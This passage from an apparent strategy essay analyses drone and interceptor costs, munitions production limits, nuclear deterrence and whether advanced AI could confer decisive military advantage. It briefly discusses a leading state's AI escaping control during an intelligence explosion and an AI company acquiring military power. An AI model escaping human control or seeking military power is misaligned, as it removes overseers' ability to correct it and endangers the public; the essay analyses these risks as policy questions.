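Merops is cheaper than the drone at the two higher prices, but would cost twice as much if the lowest estimate is right.

These ratios can mislead because they leave out what the drone would have hit. Suppose a Shahed has a 10 percent chance of destroying a $300 million E-3, and a Patriot has a 90 percent chance of stopping the Shahed. Firing the Patriot prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × $300 million, or $27 million, which is almost seven times the missile's price. If the Shahed is heading for a $1 million warehouse, the Patriot costs more than the building but may still be worth firing if people are inside.

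An interceptor that the defender can't replace in time is also worth more than its price. If a Patriot could prevent $50 million of damage by stopping a ballistic missile next week, using it to prevent $27 million of damage today would be a mistake. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reports that low stocks could force American and allied forces to save interceptors for the most dangerous threats. Cheap interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles, so they would help mainly by letting defenders stop using Patriots on Shaheds.

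A defence can also fail while it still has plenty of interceptors. Small Wars Journal points out that the United States has only 13 THAAD radars, and that THAAD interceptors are useless without one. Replacing a radar probably takes even longer than replacing the interceptors.

### Scharre's argument that the field is levelling

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 23 June 2026), Scharre, who sees military AI as a competition over adoption, looks beyond the war and thinks robotics and AI cannot give the United States another long lead like the one it had in stealth and guided weapons, because rivals can get both technologies too quickly. The Pentagon had hoped in 2014 that robotics and AI would provide such a lead.

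Cheap drones use widely available commercial parts, so the United States can't stop others from building them. He writes that Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models. He expects China's military to have models as capable as those in Maven within months, and other armed forces to get similar models too.

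He does allow for one lasting difference, in computing power. Running advanced AI for a whole armed force takes a great deal of it, and he compares it to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, and thinks slowing the spread of AI could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. Even if both sides have equally good AI, the side with more chips can use it more widely, so the competition is again partly about production.

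The war supports his argument about cheap weapons better than his argument about AI. The damage to distant bases shows that Iran could reach them, and Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, also see the war as clear evidence of precise mass. But drones did not cause all the damage, since missiles destroyed the E-3 and hit the refuelling aircraft. And there is no sign that Iran had anything like Maven, so the war cannot show whether AI makes the two sides more equal once both have it.

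### The case that American technology worked

The American government sees the war very differently. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called it a "decisive military victory" in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but there is a reasonable argument for his claim. The United States could bomb almost anything it found, and Iran could do little to stop it. American forces could also have kept fighting. Even in August, when missile stocks were very low, analysts thought the United States could escalate to a full-scale war with Iran, according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026).

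The advantage of cheap drones may also fade. The Hoover Institution argues that people often overestimate new weapons because they forget that the other side will adapt. For example, infantry responded to machine guns by spreading out. Ukraine has shown that cheap interceptors can stop most propeller-driven Shaheds, and the United States could have many more of these interceptors in its next war.

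On this view, Iran's success in the Strait of Hormuz comes more from geography than from new technology. Ships have to pass close to its coast, and Iran says tankers have hit naval mines, a much older weapon than the drone.

This account explains the air campaign better than Scharre's does, but it doesn't explain why the United States failed to get what it wanted. In April the White House said Iran had agreed to reopen the strait, but in November the British navy's monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in the area. The blockade has cost Iran a lot of oil revenue, but Iran had not given way by early December.

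### From a 39-day campaign to a long war

A 39-day campaign mainly tests the weapons each side has in stock. Neither country had time to build new factories, and an American order for Patriots placed on the first day would take more than three years to deliver. A years-long war between industrial powers would also test how fast they could expand production and redesign their weapons.

The campaign does show how much production such a war might need. The United States used 27 to 37 Patriots a day. At that rate, a year's output of 600 would last about three weeks, and the 3,203 that the Pentagon has requested would last three to four months. To sustain that rate, factories would have to make 16 to 22 times as many as they do now, and probably more in a war with China.

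A design lead might also save fewer weapons against China than against Iran. CBS News reports that the United States still has a large stock of guided bombs, which are much cheaper than cruise missiles. An aircraft has to fly fairly close to its target to drop one, which was easier in Iran after American forces attacked 1,500 air defence targets. If China's defences kept American aircraft further away, the United States would have to rely more on its scarce long-range missiles.

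American factories were also safe throughout the war with Iran. China could attack them with cyberweapons or cut off the parts and materials they import, so American production might fall when it needed to grow.

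## Whether a new weapon could make numbers irrelevant

American aircraft could hit almost anything they found in Iran, but the United States could not make Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Some people expect advanced AI to produce a weapon so good that an opponent's numbers would no longer matter. For that to happen, the weapon must defeat a larger force, its owner must be able to build enough of it, and rivals must not copy or counter it before the owner has used it.

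The last two parts are connected, because a weapon that takes longer to build gives rivals longer to respond. Suppose a country needs 400 of a new weapon, takes a year to set up production, and then makes 20 a month. It will have enough after 32 months, which is too late if a rival can copy the weapon in 24. If it made 50 a month instead, it would have enough after 20 months, before the rival could copy the weapon.

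### Three weapons of the Second World War

The atomic bomb passed the test against Japan. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. In August, one bomber destroyed Hiroshima and killed around 70,000 people at once, about 200 times as many per aircraft. This ratio far exceeds the nine-to-one limit RAND's analysts suggested for an advantage in quality. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb, though historians still argue about how much the naval blockade and the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

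The United States needed a huge industry to make even the two atomic bombs it used. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the programme that built them, at 0.4 percent of US GDP. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. More than 90 percent of its roughly $2 billion went on building plants and producing nuclear material, so a country with equally good physicists but no spare industrial capacity could not have built the bomb in time.

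The atomic bomb could finish off a nearly defeated Japan, but it was not enough to dominate the world. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb. In those four years, the United States did not force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe. It had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948.

Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, did too little damage per missile to make numbers irrelevant. The Allies could not shoot it down and did not copy it before the war ended. Germany fired about 3,000, mostly at London and Antwerp, but each carried only about a tonne of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. British bombers dropped a greater tonnage on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945 than all those missiles carried. The V-2 killed several thousand people but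 did not change the course of the war.

The Me 262 jet fighter did well in combat, but Germany could not use enough of them. It built about 1,400, but only a few hundred fought. On 18 March 1945, 37 of them attacked a formation of 1,221 American bombers and 632 escorts. They shot down 13 aircraft and lost three, but destroyed only 1 percent of the bombers. To destroy 10 percent at the same rate, Germany would have needed about 375 jets in the air at once. Germany's lead in jets was also short, since Britain had its own jet fighter in service from July 1944.

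### What the proposed weapons would need

The weapons that people expect from advanced AI need very different amounts of production:

| Weapon | What it would have to do | Physical production |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling cyberattack | Shut down an opponent's command networks or infrastructure | Very little beyond computers |
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Locate all of them at the same time | Little if existing sensors are enough; otherwise many satellites and underwater drones, plus the weapons to attack what they find |
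| Missile defence | Stop nearly every warhead | Thousands of interceptors or more, plus sensors |
| Biological weapons | Disable an opponent without harming the attacker's own people | Little compared with missiles or aircraft |
| Very small drones | Reach targets that are too numerous or too well hidden for missiles | Millions or billions of drones, and a way to carry them close |

A cyberattack comes closest to giving an advantage through design alone. It could be prepared before a rival noticed, but the victim would start repairing the damage and closing the security gaps as soon as the attack happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even countries with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks during wars. AI may change that, but a country whose power stations had stopped working would still have its missiles.

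Biological weapons also need little industry, but they are poorly suited to domination. They could spread to the attacker's own population, and the victim would still have missiles to retaliate with. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. Biological weapons pose the second danger, because they need so little production that AGI could help terrorists make them as well as the leading state.

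Very small drones are closer to an argument for production than for better weapons, because the invention would be useless without automated factories. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, writes of "billions of drones". At the 5 to 6 million a year that analysts forecast for Ukraine in 2026, making a billion would take about 180 years. Smaller drones might be much easier to make, but their small batteries would limit their range, so someone would have to get them near their targets.

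### Why nuclear retaliation matters so much

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive military advantage requires overcoming it. They write that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not be willing to lose a major city in the process. A new weapon that could defeat China's army, navy and air force would still leave China able to destroy a major American city.

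Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. Economic strength doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence either. Winter-Levy noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have little power to coerce it. He thinks disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who will run the greater risk.

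Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. A state could also combine these methods, so that its missile defence only had to stop the weapons its first strike had missed.

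### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies mainly listen for them. This has become harder as submarines have become quieter and the oceans noisier. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, and direct underwater drones to follow anything it found. But a navy would need enormous numbers of drones and sensors to watch a whole ocean, and its rival could jam them or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

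Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the obstacle has always been cost rather than physics. If AI made satellites and underwater drones cheap enough, a country could watch all the oceans at once and use the same satellites to look for missile launchers on land.

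*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last planned Columbia-class submarine had gone on its first patrol, the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes that experiments could also run ten times faster.

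Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles and move between hiding places. Finding them looks like a better problem for AI, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. The area in which a launcher could be hiding grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it, so halving that time cuts the area to a quarter. But a launcher that drove twice as fast would cancel the gain. A country can also put nets over roads and build dummy launchers, which is cheap and doesn't require AI as good as its rival's.

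An attacker also has to destroy every target at once. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and each attack were independent, it would have only a 22 percent chance of destroying them all. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine would improve the odds, but the attacker would be relying on a method it had never tried in a real attack. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

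### Missile defence and command networks

Missile defence is the clearest example of a weapon that depends on factories. Suppose 100 warheads survive a first strike, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one. Firing five interceptors at each warhead, or 500 in total, would give the defender a 97 percent chance of stopping them all. If each warhead came with nine decoys that the defender could not distinguish from it, the defender would need 5,000 interceptors for the same chance. It would need even more if the interceptors were in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the world when the attack came.

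AI could help missile defence by recognising decoys, which might save more interceptors than a new factory could make. Aschenbrenner, however, expects defence to rely on "robot factories" that would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If he is right, missile defence would make numbers more important.

Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so defending costs more than attacking. Defending would cost less if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he expects would only make the two prices equal, and a defender firing five interceptors at each missile would still spend five times as much as the attacker.

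A tenfold reduction in cost is itself ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include materials and technicians' wages, by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too, because much of their price covers research and testing. That is true of some parts, but it doesn't show that whole weapons would cost a tenth as much.

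An attack on command networks would need far less equipment. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could help disable these networks, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but could use AI to find weaknesses that would let it confuse or delay them. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are around 700 metres underground. Even cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

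### How good a first strike would have to be

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's weapons. Many academics think the number that survive hardly matters once there are enough to destroy several cities. A country with 300 warheads that lost 90 percent of them would still have 30. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, AI could give the United States more bargaining power well before the country could completely disarm an enemy.

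A president would also have to trust the AI without a full test, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every Russian submarine, and testing malware on a real nuclear network could look like the start of a war. Political restraint may also discourage an attack. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union during their nuclear monopoly partly because they thought the public would not accept it. Pimpale expects this restraint to weaken, because more accurate missiles could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions.

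The strongest challenge to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is a very fast improvement in AI, which they take seriously. Deterrence would be in danger if one country gained new abilities faster than its rival could adapt. Satellites, underwater drones and interceptors would take years to build, and the rival would see them, but better software for analysing data the leader already collects could arrive without warning.

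For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument. Pimpale shows how AI might weaken each part of a nuclear deterrent, but his attacker would have to finish several enormous projects before its rival built more missiles and decoys. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" about the subject, especially among people in the AI industry. That scepticism is reasonable for the next few years, but a discovery that nobody has yet thought of could still prove it wrong.

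Deterrence could become more dangerous even if it survived. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND report from the same year, which warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could make a country feel much less secure. That country might then build more weapons, keep them on higher alert or let junior officers launch them, all of which would make an accidental war more likely.

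### Why new designs may have to wait for factories

AI could invent a weapon quickly, but people or machines might still need time to build and test it. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos abandoned one of their main bomb designs after testing the first plutonium made in a reactor. The tiny samples they had used before had not shown that the design would fail, so they needed plutonium from an industrial plant to find out.

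Testing limits how much time faster thinking can save. In a weapons programme that spends four years on design and analysis and four on building and testing prototypes, an AI that did the design and analysis 100 times faster would cut the total from eight years to just over four.

The best reply is that AI would also reduce the amount of testing needed. Good simulations could rule out bad designs before anyone built them, and AI could choose more informative tests and learn more from each one. If simulation halved the number of prototypes, the same programme would take about two years. If AI also learned twice as much from each test, the number would halve again and the programme would take about one year. At that speed, a lead of a year or two in AI might be enough to put a new weapon into service first.

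Simulations are most reliable when people already have plenty of data. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992, relying heavily on computer models, but it had carried out more than 1,000 tests before then. AlphaFold was trained to predict protein structures using about 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, mostly through experiments. AI should therefore speed up improvements to missiles and drones more than the development of a weapon based on unfamiliar physics. This is a problem for the argument that better design will decide who has the advantage, because a weapon based on unfamiliar physics is the kind most likely to make numbers irrelevant.

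A country with many factories could also experiment faster. If it built 20 prototypes at once while its rival built two, it could try more ideas in the same time. More test ranges and laboratories would help too, so it might catch up in weapon design even with a slightly worse AI.

### Theft, sabotage and the size of the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that developing AGI first would bring a decisive advantage. They point out that a country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one using today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. If the leader's AI has improved through 30 levels, for example, its rival might have to be as far back as level 15. The best counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one, could turn a small lead into a large one. They accept that this is possible, but it depends on whether improvements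 in AI software become harder to find.

Rivals could also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would keep out a determined attack by a powerful state. They put AI companies at levels two to three and think reaching four or five would take more than a few months. AI could help companies fix their security, although it might help hackers just as much. A better reason to think the lead could survive a theft is that the thief would get only the version that existed at the time, and would need enough chips to run it. If the leader's AI kept improving quickly, the stolen copy would soon be out of date.

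Theft would be most damaging if the advantage came from software. A rival that stole a program for finding submarines could use it against the leader's own submarines within weeks, if it had suitable sensors. A rival that stole the plans for a missile defence would still have to build thousands of interceptors. But the leader would also need years to build a missile defence, and everyone would know about it before it was finished.

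That would give rivals time for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would disrupt any project that threatened to give one of them a monopoly on power, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence really would overcome nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid that danger only if China and Russia did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves.

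The leader could respond by protecting its data centres or spreading the work among many sites, and AI could help it find weaknesses before an attacker did. Nuclear deterrence would also protect the project, since bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war the attacker wanted to avoid. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might hope to keep a small attack from escalating. But states do not always carry out such attacks, even after seriously considering them. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage could therefore delay a leader, but a rival could not rely on it.

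Finally, the leader has to keep control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make this harder, because people would have less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. If the AI escaped control, no country would have gained an advantage. Supporters of racing generally expect to solve this problem, but they have not yet done so. A more practical approach is to use AI that is superhuman only at particular jobs, such as analysing sonar or designing interceptors. That would be safer, but the leader would give up much of the speed that was supposed to put it so far ahead.

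## How fast factories could turn out drones and robots

Factories have to produce the weapons whether AI makes them better or only makes armies want more of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives the most useful estimate of how fast they could do so. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand for them is nearly unlimited. Their first estimate of future output speeds up current growth by as much as wars have sped up the production of other goods. Their second is based on which factories and parts the robots would need.

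| Machine | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Few of these machines are weapons. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Drones are the main exception. If ISW's estimates are right, Russia and Ukraine made about 5 million FPV drones in 2025, equal to nearly a third of the study's world total for all drones.

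The humanoid trend is the least reliable, since it began with a few hundred machines. Barrientos reports in *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year* that the American company Figure claims to have gone from one humanoid a day to one an hour in under four months. The same article gives its output as 55 a week. At one an hour, that would take little more than two days, so one an hour is probably a peak rate.

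### How much wars have sped up production

Denain and Rivière measure growth with a yearly multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If a country's multiplier for aircraft is 2.8, its output doubles about every eight months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.8).

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
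| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes synthetic rubber, which was above it, and FPV drones, which were below it. Applying the range to today's trends gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

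The FPV figure looks too low for countries at war. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukraine's drone output at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, giving annual multipliers of about 2.8 and 1.8. Russia has also expanded ammunition production faster than the United States and Europe. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) estimates that Russian production rose from 400,000 rounds in 2021 to 7 million in 2025, roughly doubling every year.

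It is hard to say whether robot production would grow faster or slower than production of these products did. A robot that could replace a worker would attract far more private money than tanks did, but wartime governments had the power to order car companies to stop making cars. Even with that power and plenty of money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry.

### Building and refitting factories

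Output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint. Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months, and those in most Western countries take two years or more.

Western countries could save time by refitting car plants, which takes six to 10 months. The study's example is a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to 10 months. But that plant still makes cars, and switching to robots would be a bigger change.

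Refits can also fail. In 2022 the US Army hired General Dynamics to make the steel bodies of artillery shells in Mesquite, Texas. The company adapted machinery designed for an older shell because this looked faster than buying new equipment. By March 2026 the plant had received nearly $500 million and had not made one acceptable part, according to the inspector general's report described in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). The Army had wanted to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, with 30,000 of the bodies coming from Mesquite, but it was making 36,000 shells a month.

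Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, which Denain and Rivière compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. They base the estimate on Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon, which the company says will eventually make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 6,000, but it now makes 500 at most. Staffing is less of a problem, since 40,000 to 120,000 people could run all the factories, and companies could train them during construction.

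Drones need much less. The Finnish company Sensofusion sells a $2.4 million shipping container that it says can make up to 50 interceptor drones a day with a crew of three, according to Air Force Times' *‘Infrastructure is the weapon’* (2026). At that rate, about 5,500 containers, costing a total of $13 billion, could assemble 100 million drones a year if someone supplied the parts.

### The parts that would run out first

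Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for instance, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears between a motor and a joint that reduce the motor's speed and increase its force so that it can lift a limb.

The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as companies made in 2025. The actual limit is lower because other machines also need reducers. Robots with dexterous hands could also need three times as many reducers or more. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand.

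Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. Making reducers takes great precision but no clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding. With a shock, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold. If that took three years, output would be growing at least as fast as Soviet tank production did in World War II, and perhaps faster than American fighter production did.

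### What the world could make by the end of 2030

Suppose the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth for humanoids and quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière give these yearly production rates for the end of 2030:

| Machine | Achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
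| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The drone estimate seems reasonable. On current trends, the world would make about 27 million drones in 2027, so output would have to multiply by 1.6 to 2 each year to reach 100 to 200 million three years later. Ukraine's output multiplied by about 1.8 in 2025, though from a much smaller base. Without any shock, world output would reach about 56 million in 2030.

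These projections assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories and that robots don't build more robots, so they describe the period before industry is automated. A drone industry that doubled every 10 to 16 months would be growing about as fast as Forethought expects fully automated factories to grow, but it would do so by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. That can't continue for long unless the rest of the economy grows too.

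### Explosives and warheads

The study counts drones but not the explosives they would carry. An army that wanted 100 million drones a year, each with one kilogram of explosive, would need 100,000 tonnes of explosive a year. Nitro-Chem in Poland, the only major TNT producer left in Europe, makes about 10,000 tonnes a year. A new Russian plant for RDX, a more powerful explosive, has an estimated capacity of 6,000 tonnes a year. Morgan Bazilian and Matt Isler give these figures in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

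Artillery needs the same materials. A 155 mm shell contains about 10 kilograms of TNT (Tomé 2025, *TNT and nitrocellulose shortage*). The US Army's goal of 100,000 shells a month would therefore take 12,000 tonnes a year, more than Nitro-Chem's entire output.

All American RDX comes from one plant, Holston in Tennessee, which made less than 3,200 tonnes in 2006. During the Second World War, the plant made around 340 tons a day at its peak, according to the Kyiv Independent. At that rate, it would produce more than 110,000 tonnes a year, enough for all 100 million drones. So a determined country could make the explosives, but it would have to rebuild an industry first. The Army plans to more than double RDX output by July 2028. An analyst quoted in Inside Defense's *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain* thinks two rocket and missile programmes are already using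 much of the available capacity.

Raw materials could also run short. RDX production needs acetic anhydride, which is also used to make heroin, so governments control its export. Gunpowder needs nitrocellulose, which Russia used to make almost entirely from imported Central Asian cotton. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* describes Russia's efforts since 2023 to use its own wood and flax instead.

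Ukraine has already bought drones faster than the munitions they carry. NV's *Ukraine facing shortage of ammunition for FPV drones* (2025) reports that Roman Kostenko, secretary of the parliamentary defence committee, said in April 2025 that the country was not buying enough munitions for its FPV drones. Supply has since improved. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine ramps up engineering mines and UAV ammo* (2026) reports that deliveries of mines and drone munitions in the first three months of 2026 were more than half the total for all of 2025.

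Poor warheads also waste drones. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said his troops had to use six long-range drones to destroy a building that should have taken two, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. If that were typical, better warheads would help as much as tripling drone production.

Factories can also stand idle for lack of orders. The head of the arms company Ukrainian Armor says Ukraine can make more artillery ammunition than its government can afford. He also complains that the government took five months to place its orders in 2026, which left six months for production (Mukhina 2026, *Ukraine's shell factories outpace state orders, arms company chief says*). He sells ammunition, so he benefits from larger orders, but an expensive new factory does need steady orders.

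### Rocket motors and missiles

Missile production is harder to expand than drone production, partly because many missiles need solid rocket motors. The number of American companies making these motors fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017, and only one American company makes ammonium perchlorate, a key propellant ingredient. A propellant has 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients, so if a supplier closes, replacing its ingredient can mean developing the propellant again, then retesting the motor and perhaps the whole missile (Breaking Defense, *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch*, 2026).

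Spending can fix some of these problems quickly. L3Harris, one of the two motor makers, paid for new tools at a supplier of motor cases, and the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. But extra cases don't lead to extra missiles if the propellant is late. Northrop Grumman, the other maker, plans to double its motor output over four years. Several new companies have entered the business, but Hoffmann (2026) points out in *Slow Burn* that their motors still have to qualify for use and that much depends on which suppliers they choose.

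The most advanced missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*. Lockheed Martin plans to raise its capacity for the newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. That would multiply capacity by about 1.35 each year, compared with 2.8 for American fighters in the Second World War. Even this increase depends on Congress, because as of August 2026, 92 percent of the Patriots in the 2027 budget request relied on a spending bill that might not pass.

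Simpler designs could arrive sooner. Anduril, an American defence start-up, signed an agreement in May 2026 for a low-cost cruise missile and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. Producing the first missile in a new order of Tomahawks takes 34 months. The Pentagon wants about 10,000 of the cheaper ground-launched missiles by the start of 2030, but it still has to find out how well they work.

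### Cable, chips and engineers

Fibre-optic drones depend on a cable that AI data centres also use. EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* reports that the price of the type these drones need rose from about $4 to $29 a kilometre in less than three months, which would add $250 to the cost of a drone with 10 kilometres of cable. World capacity was about 90 million kilometres a year before the full-scale war. Giving 100 million drones 10 kilometres each would take 1 billion kilometres, so most drones in a force that size would need a radio link or autonomy.

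There is less evidence about guidance chips. Denain and Rivière name propellers, and "possibly chips", as the parts most likely to limit drone production eventually. The world makes over a billion smartphones a year, so a worldwide chip shortage seems less likely than a supplier cutting off one country, which could still happen to Russia. Ukraine faces the same risk with its Chinese parts. Fulco finds in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that some of them are still hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

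Skilled people are scarce too. Ukrainian companies can train assembly workers in a few weeks, but they struggle to find explosives chemists, radio specialists and engineers who can run and expand a production line, according to iDNES.cz's *Ukrajinské zbrojovky brzdí nedostatek odborníků. Firmy hledají i mezi důchodci*. One company lost its production manager to a competitor that offered triple the salary and paid for housing.

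AGI could relieve this shortage before anyone had built a useful humanoid, so Denain and Rivière's estimates, which assume human engineers, may be too low. AI would do less to shorten waits such as the time needed to qualify production. Helicon Chemical, a small Florida company trying to become the second American supplier of a propellant ingredient, expects to need 18 months to two years after the money arrives to qualify its production and start delivering.

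## Whether an AI company could acquire military power of its own

If AGI could fill the gaps in a weapons factory's engineering staff, the company that developed it would have this engineering capacity before any arms manufacturer did. The company would still need a factory, explosives, people or machines to use the weapons, and a government that let it have them.

### What AI companies have and what they lack

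Anthropic is a useful example because its disputes with the US government have made a lot of information about it public. By September 2026 its reported valuation was over $900 billion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company can't spend that sum, which is an unaudited estimate of what its shares are worth, but it would raise about $90 billion if it sold new shares worth a tenth of it. That is almost seven times the roughly $13 billion for which Sensofusion's shipping-container factories could assemble 100 million drones a year.

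Frontier AI companies also have the models, thousands of skilled employees, and enormous amounts of computing power. Some, such as xAI, own their data centres, while others, such as Anthropic, rent much of their computing power from Amazon and Google. A company that rents is easier to stop, because a government can order the owner of the data centre to cut it off.

AI companies lack weapons plants, territory, soldiers and the legal right to use force. Companies have had all four before. In the early 1800s the British East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers and used them to conquer much of India. But it had a royal charter that allowed it to raise an army, it collected taxes from the land it conquered, and its headquarters in India were months by sea from London. Even so, the British government gradually tightened its control and took over the company's army and territory in 1858.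 An AI company in California has no such charter, and federal agents could reach it within hours.

### Supplying a government

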